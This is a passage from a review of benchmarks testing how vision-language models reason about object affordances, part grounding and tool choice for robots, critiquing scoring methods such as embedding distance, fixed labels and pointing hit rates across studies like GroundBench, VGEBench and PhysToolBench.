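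Suppose LB is 0.30, UB is 0.80 and a model's descriptions have a median distance of 0.45. Then HCD is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30. An HCD of 0 means the model's answers are as close to people's answers as those answers are to each other, and 1 means they are about as far away as a description of a different scene. The score can be negative if a model's answers are more typical than most individual people's.

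Affordance answers had an average HCD 0.178 higher than answers in the other four groups. With the bounds in the example, that would be 0.089 more raw cosine distance. Models found sensory tasks, such as imagining a scene's sounds and smells, nearly as difficult. When they received the same instructions as people, their HCD was 0.171 higher for affordance answers and 0.163 higher for sensory answers than for general-knowledge answers.

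Rewriting the prompts brought the models closer to people on the sensory, emotional and prediction tasks, but had no detectable effect on affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models were no better at affordances, but the evidence for this is limited. The estimated trend was towards improvement, and its 95% interval, from −0.002 to 0.06, overlaps heavily with the interval of 0.01 to 0.07 for sensory tasks, where they report progress. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025.

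### Is the gap just verbosity?

The models wrote an average of 56 words per description and people wrote 14. This difference in length could increase the distance between their embeddings even when both gave the same answer. If a person writes "on the bench by the wall" and a model recommends the same bench but also mentions its cushions, the lighting and the view, the extra details change the embedding of the model's description.

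But the models were wordy in every task, so verbosity could explain why affordances scored worst only if it was a bigger problem there. In a second experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues found that descriptions did not differ significantly between the task groups in length, variety of vocabulary, similarity among their words or emotional tone. They conclude that the gap reflects something deeper than style.

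That makes verbosity less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out. With only 15 tasks, a moderate difference between groups could go undetected. Extra words may also lower similarity scores more when people list only verbs, as in one of the affordance tasks, than when they describe a scene in whole sentences. A more direct test would be to cut every model's answer to the length of a typical human answer and score it again.

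The second experiment also tested six other explanations and found no support for three of them. Affordance prompts weren't significantly longer than general-knowledge prompts, and the models' answers to them weren't more hedged or more generic.

To test whether the models' errors came from their vision, one of the researchers described each scene's layout in writing, with distances in metres. Six models did the walking and sitting tasks from these texts instead of the photographs, and their average HCD rose from 0.16 to 0.22. People given the same texts had an HCD of 0.11, so the texts contained much of the necessary information. The researchers conclude that the models' image encoders didn't cause the errors.

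That conclusion seems too strong. People who see the photographs have an HCD of about zero by definition, so the models trailed people by about 0.16 when both had the photographs. They trailed by about 0.11 when both had the texts. The larger gap with photographs could reflect a problem with vision.

Telling the models where the viewer was standing helped a little, mainly in the sitting task. The sixth explanation concerns training data. Rosenberg and colleagues compared two large collections of image captions with how-to articles from WikiHow. The captions often contained spatial phrases such as "path through the forest", but they rarely addressed the reader as "you", while the WikiHow articles did so very often. Models may therefore have seen many descriptions of layouts but few that connect a layout to what someone there could do. The comparison can't show whether this caused the gap.

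### Human-like answers and possible actions

Even an HCD of zero wouldn't show that an action is possible. Someone who sees a photograph of a locked drawer will probably say to pull the handle. A model that gives the same answer will match them perfectly, but the drawer won't open. Conversely, a robot with a suction cup might open a drawer by its smooth front. Few people would suggest that, so a model that did would score worse even though its answer was useful.

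The sitting task has a similar limitation. A model's answers can differ from people's because it chose a surface that would collapse or because it chose a sturdy step that nobody mentioned. Both count as distance from the human answers under HCD. Rosenberg and colleagues designed HCD to measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, but a robot's designer needs to know whether the chosen surface would hold someone.

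### What people accept and similarity misses

Bai and Pezzelle (2025), in *If I feel smart, I will do the right thing*, scored model-generated actions using both similarity and human judges. Each item paired a photograph of people with an intention, such as "If I feel athletic", which the model had to complete with a suitable action. They tested four open models, all now several years old.

The automatic score was BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words instead of giving each text a single embedding. An answer counted as correct if it was more similar to the reference action than to any of four wrong ones, so guessing would score about 20%. Six people also judged whether 50 answers from each model were plausible.

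BLIP-2 scored 49.5% with BERTScore, but people accepted 77% of its answers. The other three models scored between 31.5% and 32.9% with BERTScore, and people accepted between 40% and 45% of their answers. Both methods ranked BLIP-2 first, but its lead was about 17 points with BERTScore and at least 32 with people. Measuring similarity to a single reference probably missed many good answers, especially from BLIP-2, which gave the most.

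The two sets of percentages measure slightly different things. The human judges saw only a small sample, and "plausible" is an easier standard than "closest to the reference". But the judges could also be stricter when an answer didn't fit the scene. In one photograph, people were playing a video game near a pool table, and the intention was to socialise. The reference was to play the Wii with friends. BLIP-2 suggested playing pool with the guys, which is worded similarly, but the judges rejected it because everyone was busy with the video game.

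### Other ways to score an answer

With a fixed set of labels, the software doesn't have to interpret wording. If the choices are "push", "pull" and "lift" and the correct answer is "pull", then "push" is wrong, however similar the two words are. Bai and Pezzelle also ran their test with five actions to choose from, and BLIP-2 scored 75.7%, close to the human score of 79.0%.

Fixed labels can also mislead. The other three models scored between 20.0% and 35.5% and tended to choose whichever options came first, so their scores partly reflect the order of the options rather than a judgement about the scene. BLIP-2 still scored 59.1% without the photograph, so many of the answers could be guessed from the text alone. To avoid this, a test about drawers would need to include some that open with a push, and a version without images for comparison.

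Jones and colleagues propose using human judges instead. The judges need to know what the robot can do, or they will judge the action as if a human hand were doing it. They also make mistakes. Bai and Pezzelle mixed in 20 clear-cut cases to check their six judges, and each judge got at least 75% of them right.

A language model can do the same job more cheaply. It processes the answer and the reference together, which should help it detect when one word reverses the action. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that most encoders that embed each text separately handled negation poorly. Nearly all the models that process both texts together did well, as did most of the language models.

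But two model judges can apply very different standards. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged small edits to texts, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One accepted 44% to 72% of the harmless edits, such as synonym swaps, and the other accepted 88% to 97%. The edits didn't involve affordances, but changing the judge could plausibly shift an affordance benchmark's scores by a similar amount. Benchmark designers should have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts and publish how often they agree with it.

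Execution is the only one of these methods that tests the physical action. If a robot pulls the handle and the drawer opens, this shows that pulling works for that robot and that drawer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the gripper may have slipped even though "pull" was the right answer. Trying every proposed action is also slow and risks breaking things.

Farzulla suggests a test that needs fewer resources but would still address feasibility. It would fix the object in advance, ask every model the same question about it, and check the proposed use against an explicit account of what the agent can do. For a drawer, the model could give the action, the part and the direction of movement as separate answers. "Push" would then count as an error even if the model correctly named "drawer handle" as the part.

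## Do models fail to find the part, or not know what to do with it?

When a model gives the wrong action for an object, it may not know how the part works, or it may be describing a different part from the one in the answer key. A model that doesn't know what buttons and drawers do can't choose a robot's actions, but one that knows and describes the wrong part could still be useful if another program found the part first. A single accuracy score, such as the 0.396 that models averaged on articulated objects in the ManipBench benchmark, doesn't show which problem caused the errors.

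In September 2026, Sattigeri tried to separate these two failures by asking models about the same pictures with and without the name of the part. The results strongly suggested that the models had trouble choosing the part, but a follow-up study showed that the name may have given away many of the answers.

### Nineteen objects and three prompts

The test objects came from GAPartNet, a collection of 3D models of articulated objects with labelled parts. Sattigeri rendered 19 of them with everything closed and chose one target part on each. The type of part determined the correct action: "push" for a button, "pull" for a drawer or hinged door, and "lift-vertical" for a lid. Sattigeri left out knobs because one picture doesn't always show how they work.

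Ten of the objects had a part to pull, including two safes, two refrigerators and an oven. Eight had a button to push: two cameras, two remote controls, a printer, a keyboard, a phone and a toilet. The last was a cooking pot with a lid to lift.

Eight models answered three prompts about each picture:

- The open prompt asked what motion a robot should apply. The model chose the part and picked one of five action labels.
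- The named-part prompt specified the part and offered the same five labels.
- The prose prompt specified the part and asked for a description in ordinary words, with no labels.

| Model | Accuracy, open prompt | Accuracy, part named | Buttons right, open prompt | Buttons right, part named | Buttons right, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
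| GPT-4o mini | 0.263 | 0.842 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.474 | 0.947 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.474 | 0.789 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.158 | 0.789 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.368 | 0.789 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.368 | 0.895 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
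| Always "pull" | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – |

With the open prompt, "push" was correct in 64 cases (eight objects and eight models), but GPT-5 gave that answer only once and the other models never did. Always answering "pull" would have scored 0.526, a baseline that no model reached. Naming the part raised accuracy by 0.32 to 0.63, and every model then beat the baseline.

### How to pick up a camera

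After reading the open-prompt answers, Sattigeri concluded that the models did badly on pushing because they answered about a different part from the one in the answer key. This is a simpler explanation than that they don't understand pushing. Asked what a robot should do with a camera, the models explained how to pick it up, but the answer key was about a button on it. The same thing happened with all eight push objects, for which the models named parts such as "camera body", "paper sheet" and "lid front edge", and never a button. If this explanation is right, even GPT-5's one correct "push" was about some other part.

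The answers to the prose prompt support this explanation. With no labels to choose from, the models described pressing for six to eight of the eight buttons. One answer described a button that moves inward when pressed and springs back. Sattigeri wrote a generous list of words that counted as "push" before running the test.

Sattigeri concludes that the main bottleneck is part grounding, meaning that the models fail to find the right part. But the open prompt didn't give the robot a goal. A person asked what to do with a camera might also pick it up, even if they knew where the button was. The camera example is good evidence that the prompt was ambiguous, but weaker evidence that the models can't find buttons. A prompt such as "turn the camera on" would test more directly whether they can.

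Most of the improvement in the table came from buttons. Across the eight models, naming the part raised the number of correct answers about buttons from 1 to 63 out of 64. For the doors, drawers and lid, the number rose only from 48 to 60 out of 88, fewer than the 80 that always answering "pull" would have got right.

Even with the part identified, almost a third of the models' answers about doors, drawers and the lid were wrong. Sattigeri doesn't break down those errors. Some may come from the labels, since a hinged door both turns and moves towards the person pulling it. Still, the errors suggest that naming the part isn't enough for the models to answer reliably.

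### A good score for guessing the centre

If models have trouble finding parts, they should also have trouble pointing to them. Sattigeri tested this on the 19 renders and on 28 photographs of hand tools from the UMD collection. At first, a point counted as a hit if its distance from the correct point was no more than 15% of the image's diagonal. Four of the eight models scored 1.000 on the photographs.

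A program that always chose the centre of the image scored 0.929 on the photographs and 0.947 on the renders. The objects were in the middle of the pictures, so the correct points covered only 32% of the image's width and 14% of its height, and the threshold was generous enough that the centre nearly always counted as correct.

The average distance between the predicted and correct points is more informative:

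| Model | Hit rate, photographs | Hit rate, renders | Average distance, photographs | Average distance, renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.0226 | 0.2226 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.0356 | 0.1744 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.421 | 0.0631 | 0.2363 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.000 | 0.421 | 0.0955 | 0.2262 |
| Always the centre | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.0968 | 0.1438 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.929 | 0.368 | 0.1327 | 0.2693 |
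| GPT-4o mini | 0.786 | 0.737 | 0.1367 | 0.2069 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.368 | 0.1620 | 0.2485 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.429 | 0.579 | 0.1765 | 0.2089 |

On the photographs, three models were clearly better than the centre. Claude Opus 5 had a perfect hit rate, but on average it was barely closer to the correct point than the centre. The other four models were further away. On the renders, the centre beat every model.

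Sattigeri takes the poor results on the renders as further evidence that models struggle to find parts. However, the results may be partly due to the same problem as with the camera, where a point on the body is a good place to pick it up but counts as a miss if the correct point is on a button.

The first version of the action labels was also wrong for 4 of the 19 objects. Sattigeri worked out each label from how far the part could travel and in which direction. One keyboard key travelled slightly too far to count as a button, so it was labelled "pull". Two drawers were labelled "lift-vertical" because they moved along the axis (0, 0, 1), which looks like "up" but pointed out of the front of the furniture. The fourth was probably the pot lid, because the same rule would have labelled it "pull". Correcting the labels raised every model's score.

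### Six amounts of information

The named-part prompt can also give away the answer. The word "button" suggests pushing, so a model could answer correctly without finding the button or even looking at the picture.

To separate these possibilities, *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) gave three OpenAI models different amounts of information about the same 19 objects. The models had to name the part, its action and its location. The table gives the share of actions that were correct.

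| Condition | Information besides the picture | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | None | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Object named | Type of object | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Region given | Type of object, and a point and box for the part | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Part named | Type of object and type of part | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Part and region | Type of object, type of part, point and box | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
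| Joint data added | All of the above, plus the type of joint and its axis | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Always "pull" | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The "region given" condition adds the part's location to the information in "object named", "part named" adds the part's name, and "part and region" adds both. Comparing the first two shows whether the location or the name helps a model more.

The first two conditions are still ambiguous because they don't give a goal. Sattigeri also tried a scoring method that accepted any labelled part of the object if the model gave the right action for it. A washing machine's door would then be as good an answer as one of its buttons. With the object named, the scores fell to 0.21, 0.05 and 0.16, because a model now had to name a labelled part to get any credit, and "camera body" presumably wasn't one.

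### A box without a name

Giving the models the region makes clear which part the question is about, but it hardly helped. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each scored 0.26, the same as when they were given only the type of object. GPT-5 got 10 of the 19 right, the same number it would have got by always answering "pull".

The models had evidently read the coordinates, since the points they gave were almost always in the right place, but this doesn't show that they had examined that part of the picture. In a separate trial on 50 tool images, Qwen3-VL-8B received the correct point and copied it exactly every time. Sattigeri concludes that such a score measures only whether a model can copy a number.

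The boxes were also imprecise. Only seven were exact, for six doors and a drawer, so all eight buttons had approximate boxes centred on a point that Sattigeri had checked. A slightly oversized box around a camera's button would contain mostly camera, so a model might reasonably interpret the box as marking the camera's body. The test would be worth repeating with exact boxes drawn on the pictures.

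When given the name of the part instead, the models scored 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68, all above the constant answer. But in this set of objects, every part of a given type has the same action: buttons are pushed, drawers and hinged doors are pulled, and lids are lifted. A program with those rules could get all 19 right from the part names alone.

In the first study, Sattigeri proposed running a part detector and then asking the model about the part it found. But these results suggest that the model may still choose the wrong action if the detector returns only a box. If the detector also returns a name such as "button", a short list of rules could choose the action as well as the model, at least for parts as conventional as these.

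### Removing the picture

Sattigeri checked how much the models relied on the pictures by sending the same prompts without them. The table shows how many of the 19 actions each model got right with and without the picture.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region given | 5, then 5 | 5, then 9 | 10, then 11 |
| Part named | 14, then 11 | 13, then 12 | 13, then 17 |
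| Part and region | 16, then 9 | 13, then 12 | 17, then 17 |
| Joint data added | 13, then 11 | 10, then 10 | 15, then 17 |

GPT-5 did at least as well without the picture in all four conditions. With the part named, it got four more objects right. This fits the idea that it chose the action from the part's name, but it may still have used the picture when it had one.

GPT-5 mini's scores barely changed when the prompt named the part. When the prompt gave only the region, the model scored higher without the picture than with it, but still below a baseline that always gives the same answer. Sattigeri treats the model's results as uninformative.

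GPT-4o mini did worse without the picture in every condition that named the part. Its score fell from 16 to 9 when the prompt gave both the part and the region. The picture evidently affected its answers even though the part's name was enough to determine the action. But GPT-4o mini rarely followed the required answer format, and the software had to recover nearly all its answers in the picture runs. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

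### Two scores for GPT-5

GPT-5 gave 18 correct answers out of 19 (0.947) in the first study when the part was named, but 13 (0.68) on the same objects in GroundBench. GPT-4o mini also fell, from 16 to 14, while GPT-5 mini got 13 both times.

The first study had models choose from five actions, but GroundBench offered eleven because it used one list for both the articulated objects and the hand tools. The added actions included "grasp" and "wrap-grasp", which are sensible for a door handle but were never the correct answer for the 19 articulated objects. Sattigeri reports that models sometimes chose tool actions when they had little information about the part.

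The longer list can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 chose from the same eleven actions without the picture and got 17 right. Perhaps seeing a handle made "grasp" a more likely answer. GroundBench also asked for the part and its location in the same reply, which could have affected the choice of action, and so could chance. One model's score on the same objects changed by 0.26 between two versions of a similar question. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the first study when the prompt named the part.

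### Joint data that didn't help

Adding the joint data lowered all three models' scores for choosing the action on the articulated objects, by between two and three objects each. On the 28 tool photographs, two models fell from 1.00 to 0.93 and the third stayed the same.

The tool photographs add little evidence about choosing actions, because "grasp" was the correct answer for all of them. Sattigeri doesn't explain the drops, but the data may have been misleading. A button and a drawer both have sliding joints, so the type of joint doesn't distinguish pushing from pulling. The axes may also have misled the models, because GAPartNet gives each axis in the object's own frame of reference. Sattigeri's first labelling rule treated two drawers as lids for this reason, and a model that received the axis (0, 0, 1) for a drawer could easily make the same mistake.

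A robot's control software could easily use the same numbers if it had the object's position and orientation in the room, so the result is weak evidence about whether joint data help a robot. It does suggest that adding correct facts to a prompt won't always improve the answer.

### Asking about a different part

A model might also ignore the named part and give the object's usual action. For example, it might answer "pull" for anything on a washing machine because people pull the door open. Sattigeri tested for this by keeping the picture the same and naming a different part of the same object.

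Doing this with the original objects produced 247 questions, but the correct action changed in only 19 of them. Most of the others swapped similar parts, such as one keyboard key for another. Sattigeri therefore searched the larger collection for objects with parts that needed different actions, which yielded 74 questions about 32 objects.

GPT-4o mini gave the new part's action in 66% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 84% and GPT-5 in 86%. GPT-4o mini gave the original part's action instead in 8% of cases, GPT-5 mini in none and GPT-5 in 7%. So the models usually responded to the part in the question. Sattigeri didn't repeat this test without the pictures, so the models may again have relied on the part's name.

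The models consistently did poorly on the nine questions in which the correct action changed from "push" to "lift-vertical", a failure the averages don't show. GPT-4o mini got three of them right, GPT-5 mini two and GPT-5 none. GPT-5 made about ten errors in the whole test, so these nine account for nearly all of them.

The awkward label "lift-vertical" may explain some of GPT-5's nine failures, but it doesn't explain the five in which the model answered "push", the action for the original part. GPT-5 used "lift-vertical" only twice in its 356 answers across GroundBench, and a person might naturally say "open" or "pull up" for a lid. Asking for the action in ordinary words, as in the first study's prose prompt, would help to show whether the problem is the label or the lid.

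### What nineteen objects can show

In the first study, naming the part in the prompt raised correct answers about buttons from 1 of 64 to 63 of 64, an effect too large to be chance. Models from three developers showed the same pattern. But the 64 answers concern only eight objects, and all eight targets are buttons. The result is therefore strong evidence about how models respond to questions about those buttons, but much weaker evidence about switches, levers or latches.

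Comparisons between individual models are weak, as Sattigeri acknowledges. With only 19 objects, each one changes a model's score by about 0.05. In GroundBench, GPT-5 got 10 of the 19 right when given the region. The 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.74, so its true accuracy could be well above or below that of always giving the same answer. GPT-5 got only three more objects right when given the part's name instead of the region. GPT-4o mini gained nine and GPT-5 mini gained eight, which is better evidence that the name helps more than the region.

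Testing whether models can infer how a part moves would require objects that work differently from most of their type, such as push-to-open drawers. Every target in the set works in the conventional way, so a model that relies on the convention would give the same answers as one that works out the mechanism from the picture, even if more objects of the same kind were added.

### Naming the part in photographs

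*InstructPart* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the finding step more directly, using 2,400 photographs of 48 kinds of everyday object. Some questions name the part, such as "handle of the microwave", while others give a task and leave the model to work out the part. The model must mark the part's pixels in both cases, so knowing its name isn't enough.

Ten models from 2023 and 2024 averaged an IoU of 22.6 out of 100 when the question named the part and 17.5 when it gave only the task. The gap falls to about three points without VLPart, which scored 22.1 with names and almost zero with tasks. VLPart matches names to regions and wasn't designed to interpret instructions.

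Naming the part therefore did little to help these models locate it. This is consistent with the large gain in Sattigeri's first study, because choosing "push" for a named button doesn't require locating it. The models are old, but the distinction between locating a part and choosing an action for it still applies.

Newer models that can point have also had trouble with named parts. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (Jhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pointing to objects with pointing to parts on PACO, a collection of photographs with labelled parts. Molmo-7B pointed correctly to 85.4% of objects but only 48.7% of parts, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 83.8% of objects and 40.7% of parts.

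Both models did better on InstructPart's task questions, hitting about 71% of the parts, even though those questions often don't name the part. The choice of photographs can evidently matter more than whether the question names the part. Large, clearly visible parts will be easier to hit, no matter how the question describes them.

Jhang and colleagues also found that a model may process information about a part's location without being able to write it as coordinates. They took a model with no training in pointing, left it unchanged, and trained a small add-on to convert its internal attention patterns into a point. On InstructPart, this raised the hit rate from 3.3% to 78.3%. Some of the gain came from the add-on's own training on correct masks. But the attention patterns must have contained useful information about where the parts were, so much of this model's failure to find parts was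 a failure to report their position.

### Household devices with a goal

*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models the goal that Sattigeri's prompts lacked. Its benchmark, VGEBench, simulates 968 devices, including coffee machines, hair dryers and alarm clocks. A model receives an instruction such as "Turn on the flashlight" and can look at the device from several sides. It then chooses a point and an action, such as pressing or rotating. The action works only if the point is on the right component and the movement is correct.

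Gemini 3 Flash completed 54.3% of the tasks, and the next best of the six models completed 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues sorted Gemini's errors by type, as well as the errors of people who attempted a sample of 149 tasks through the same interface.

| Type of error | Share of Gemini's errors | Share of people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Point not on any working component | 35.5% | 26.2% |
| Wrong component | 30.6% | 36.8% |
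| Right component, wrong action | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Right action, wrong setting or direction | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Waiting when nothing would happen | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Turning to an unhelpful view | 16.7% | 20.2% |

The first two rows make up 66.1% of Gemini's errors, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that locating components is the main bottleneck. That agrees with Sattigeri's first conclusion. But the same two rows make up 63.0% of people's errors, and people can presumably find buttons in general. The shares may partly reflect which mistakes are easy to make on these devices.

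The way the errors are sorted also favours this conclusion. An error counts as a wrong action only if the model has found the right component. If a model presses in the wrong place when it should have rotated a knob, only the wrong place is counted. When a model tries the wrong action on the right component, the simulator returns a message that the component works, "but not in this way", which helps the model correct itself. Gemini completed 62.9% of the individual steps in these tasks, but only 12.9% with the fewest possible moves, so it often needed more than one attempt.

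Comparing Gemini with people on the same 149 tasks gives better evidence. People completed 74.5% of the tasks and Gemini completed 56.4%. People's points landed on a working component more often, and a smaller share of their errors came from missing every component. Inaccurate pointing therefore probably explains some of the gap.

Choosing the wrong component is a different kind of mistake. In one example, Gemini had to set a hair dryer to hot air. It found both switches on the handle, but misidentified the upper one as the temperature control and pushed it. A better part detector wouldn't fix that unless it could also identify each switch's function.

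### Appliances with manuals

A manual can supply that missing information. In *RealAppliance*, Gao, Long and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of 100 real appliances, gave models the appliances' manuals, and tested finding parts and planning actions separately.

In the finding test, the model received the manual and the name of a part and had to draw a box around that part in a picture of the appliance. GPT-5's boxes had an average IoU of 12.2 out of 100, and most scored below 5. Gao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble matching the manual's drawings to an appliance seen from another angle. Some other models' scores may reflect the coordinate format instead. For example, both versions of RoboBrain 2.0, a model designed for robots, scored zero on every type of appliance.

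In the planning test, a model writes a list of steps using a fixed set of actions, without having to locate anything in the picture. A plan counts as correct only if every action and setting is right. The plans averaged between seven and eight steps, and GPT-5 got 1.2% of them right. Gao and colleagues found wrong actions, wrong parts and missing steps among the errors. One model used "Set" for a knob when the correct action was "Rotate". A person might talk about setting a knob, but a robot's controller would still need the instruction to turn it.

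Models also struggled when they had to choose only the next step after something had changed, such as a door coming open. GPT-5 was right 29.6% of the time, and in the cases Gao and colleagues examined, the most common error was choosing the wrong action. These errors are hard to explain by poor pointing alone, though some may be partly due to wording.

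## Can models choose a tool and the place to hold it?

To open a drawer, a robot needs to find only the handle, but to drive in a nail, it has to hold one part of a hammer and strike with another. A knife also has separate parts for holding and cutting, and AffordanceLLM mixed them up.

### One part to hold and another to use

Where a robot holds a tool affects what the tool can do. If a robot swings a hammer by turning its wrist at a rate ω, the head moves at speed v = ωr, where r is the distance from the grip to the head. Holding the hammer 25 cm from the head instead of 10 cm makes the head move two and a half times as fast, but it also gives the blow more leverage to twist the handle in the gripper. The system in *Physics-Constrained Robot Grasp Planning for Dynamic Tool Use* (2025) therefore selects grasps that suit both the task and the forces involved.

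The best place to hold a tool also depends on the task. To hand a hammer to a person, the robot should hold the head and leave the handle free. *LLM-Handover* (2025) describes earlier systems in which a robot held a pan by its body for the same reason. A model that has learned only where people usually hold a hammer would wrongly choose the handle for a handover.

Two systems can adapt the grasp to the task fairly often. In *OVAL-Grasp* (Tong, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the parts to hold and the parts to avoid, and a vision-language model finds them in the image. The tests covered 20 household objects with three tasks each, and the system selected the right part 80% of the time in cluttered scenes. *GraspMolmo* (2025) reports a correct grasp prediction in 70.4% of 54 real-world trials, more than twice the rate of the next best method. One task was to dump the flowers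 out of a vase, which requires a grasp that lets the robot turn the vase over. Both figures measure the choice of part or grasp, not how often the robot completed the task.

Choosing the right pair of parts does not determine how the robot should move the tool. Zhou, Gu and colleagues point out in *Towards zero-shot robot tool manipulation in industrial context* that scraping off putty requires a steady force and tightening a bolt requires the tool to be at a particular angle.

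### When the usual tool is missing

A robot without a hammer might pound with a pan. The word "pan" is associated with cooking, so the model has to predict whether the object is hard and heavy enough to pound with, and easy enough to hold.

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested tool choice separately from locating and holding the tool. Its roughly 1,000 pictures showed numbered objects, and models answered with the numbers of the tools needed for a task, or "None". Some questions had an ordinary tool for the job, some had a broken one, and the hardest required improvisation, such as using a coin to tighten a flat-head screw.

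| Who answered | Ordinary tool | Broken tool | Improvised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five people | 96.2% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| Worst of five people | 91.7% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| o3 | 93.0% | 22.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 36.8% | 46.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.7% | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| Prismatic-7B | 7.0% | 56.0% | 1.0% |

The best models matched people on ordinary tools but fell far behind on improvised ones. Prismatic-7B had the highest score of the 32 models on broken tools because it nearly always answered "None". The stronger models often chose a tool that wouldn't work, which would be a more serious problem for a robot than failing to think of an improvised tool such as a coin.

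A model can also choose badly because it hasn't seen the right tool in the picture. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on listing every tool in a picture and, separately, on planning which tools to use for a job and in what order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7 out of 100 for listing tools, but only 21.0% of its plans were entirely correct. In 42% to 61% of their errors, the models chose a visible tool with a similar function instead of the right one. Ma and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack knowledge of what tools are for.

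The drop from 58.7 to 21.0 overstates that problem, because a plan counted as correct only if it listed every required tool, three on average, in the right order. A human annotator got only 38% of plans right, or 75% on very familiar subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped refine the answer key, which may have contributed to its top score.

Newer models can both choose a tool and locate it precisely. In *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing tabletop jobs with ordinary and improvised tools, then asked models which tools in the scene could do each job. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 80%. The scoring was generous, since a model could name several tools and only one had to match the tool the person had used.

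Elmoghany and colleagues scored the boxes only when the model had named the right tool, which separates locating a tool from choosing it. GPT-6 Astra's boxes had an average IoU of 0.891. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right tool almost as often, at 78.1%, but its boxes averaged only 0.010. A score that low suggests a mismatch in coordinate format, especially as Gemini 4 Argon drew the best boxes in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. However accurate, a box around a whole tool doesn't show where to hold it.

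How well a robot performs can vary between tools even when it doesn't have to choose one. In separate tests of robot control, Elmoghany and colleagues specified both the tool and the action. The method with the best average scooped nuts in 66.8% of attempts with a ladle and 31.3% with a scooper.

### Choosing among seven sticks

Choosing an improvised tool is harder when all the candidates look plausible. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to pull a toy puck within reach. It could use two crowbars, two canes, a selfie stick, a yoga stick or a curtain hanger. The researchers tried the objects on the real robot to see which worked, then gave GPT-5.2 a photograph of them all.

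For a task with N suitable tools, the score was the share of a method's top N guesses that were suitable. GPT-5.2 averaged 20% over ten runs. It scored zero on two other tasks, scooping sweets from a bowl and finding a platform for a four-legged robot to step on. Supplying the objects' 3D shapes didn't help.

Akbulut and colleagues' own method scored 90% for pulling, 40% for scooping and 66.7% for the platform. It also uses GPT-5.2, but only to suggest which features of a tool might matter. The robot starts with a tool it can already use, such as a toy hockey stick, and GPT-5.2 suggests features such as shaft length, blade angle and mass. Software changes these features on a 3D model of the tool, and a simulator tests which changes make the task fail. The robot then checks whether each new object's features fall within the range that worked.

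GPT-5.2 missed only about 4% of the features that mattered, so it seems to be much better at naming the properties a tool needs than at judging which objects have them. But the crowbars were too heavy for the arm, and a photograph doesn't show an object's weight. The robot measured a tool's weight by lifting it, which GPT-5.2 couldn't do.

### From a tool's name to a region in space

*GROW2* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to choose both the tool and its parts. The system is a chain, like the pairing of Qwen3-VL with SAM 3.

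GPT-5.2 first lists the objects on the table and their parts, such as a pan's handle and rim. It then receives the instruction and chooses the target, the tool, the part of the target to act on, the part of the tool to hold and the part of the tool to use. To cut a cake without a knife, it might choose a plate and select the rim for both holding and cutting. If an object has no separate parts, as with a ruler, the model can select the whole object for both holding and use.

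The robot has only one colour image with depth measurements, which doesn't show the far side of each object. A program called SAM3D reconstructs the full shapes of the tool and the target. The system renders those shapes from several viewpoints, and SAM 3 marks the named part in each view. The system then combines the marked areas into a region on the object's 3D surface.

A grasp planner proposes ways to hold the tool within the chosen region. Deng and colleagues wrote rules for how the tool should move in five tasks. For pounding, the system turns the tool so that its striking region faces the target from above, then moves it until the two touch. If the motion planner can't find a path without collisions, the system tries another grasp or another position for the tool.

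For the plate, the answer "rim" doesn't specify which side to hold and which to cut with, so the geometric step has to keep the gripper out of the cake.

### How well GROW2 works

Deng and colleagues tested GROW2 in 100 simulated scenes with a single robot arm. Each scene had a target and three to five other objects, at least one of which could be used for the task. GROW2 had the highest success rate on all five tasks: pounding, cutting, lifting, sweeping and pouring.

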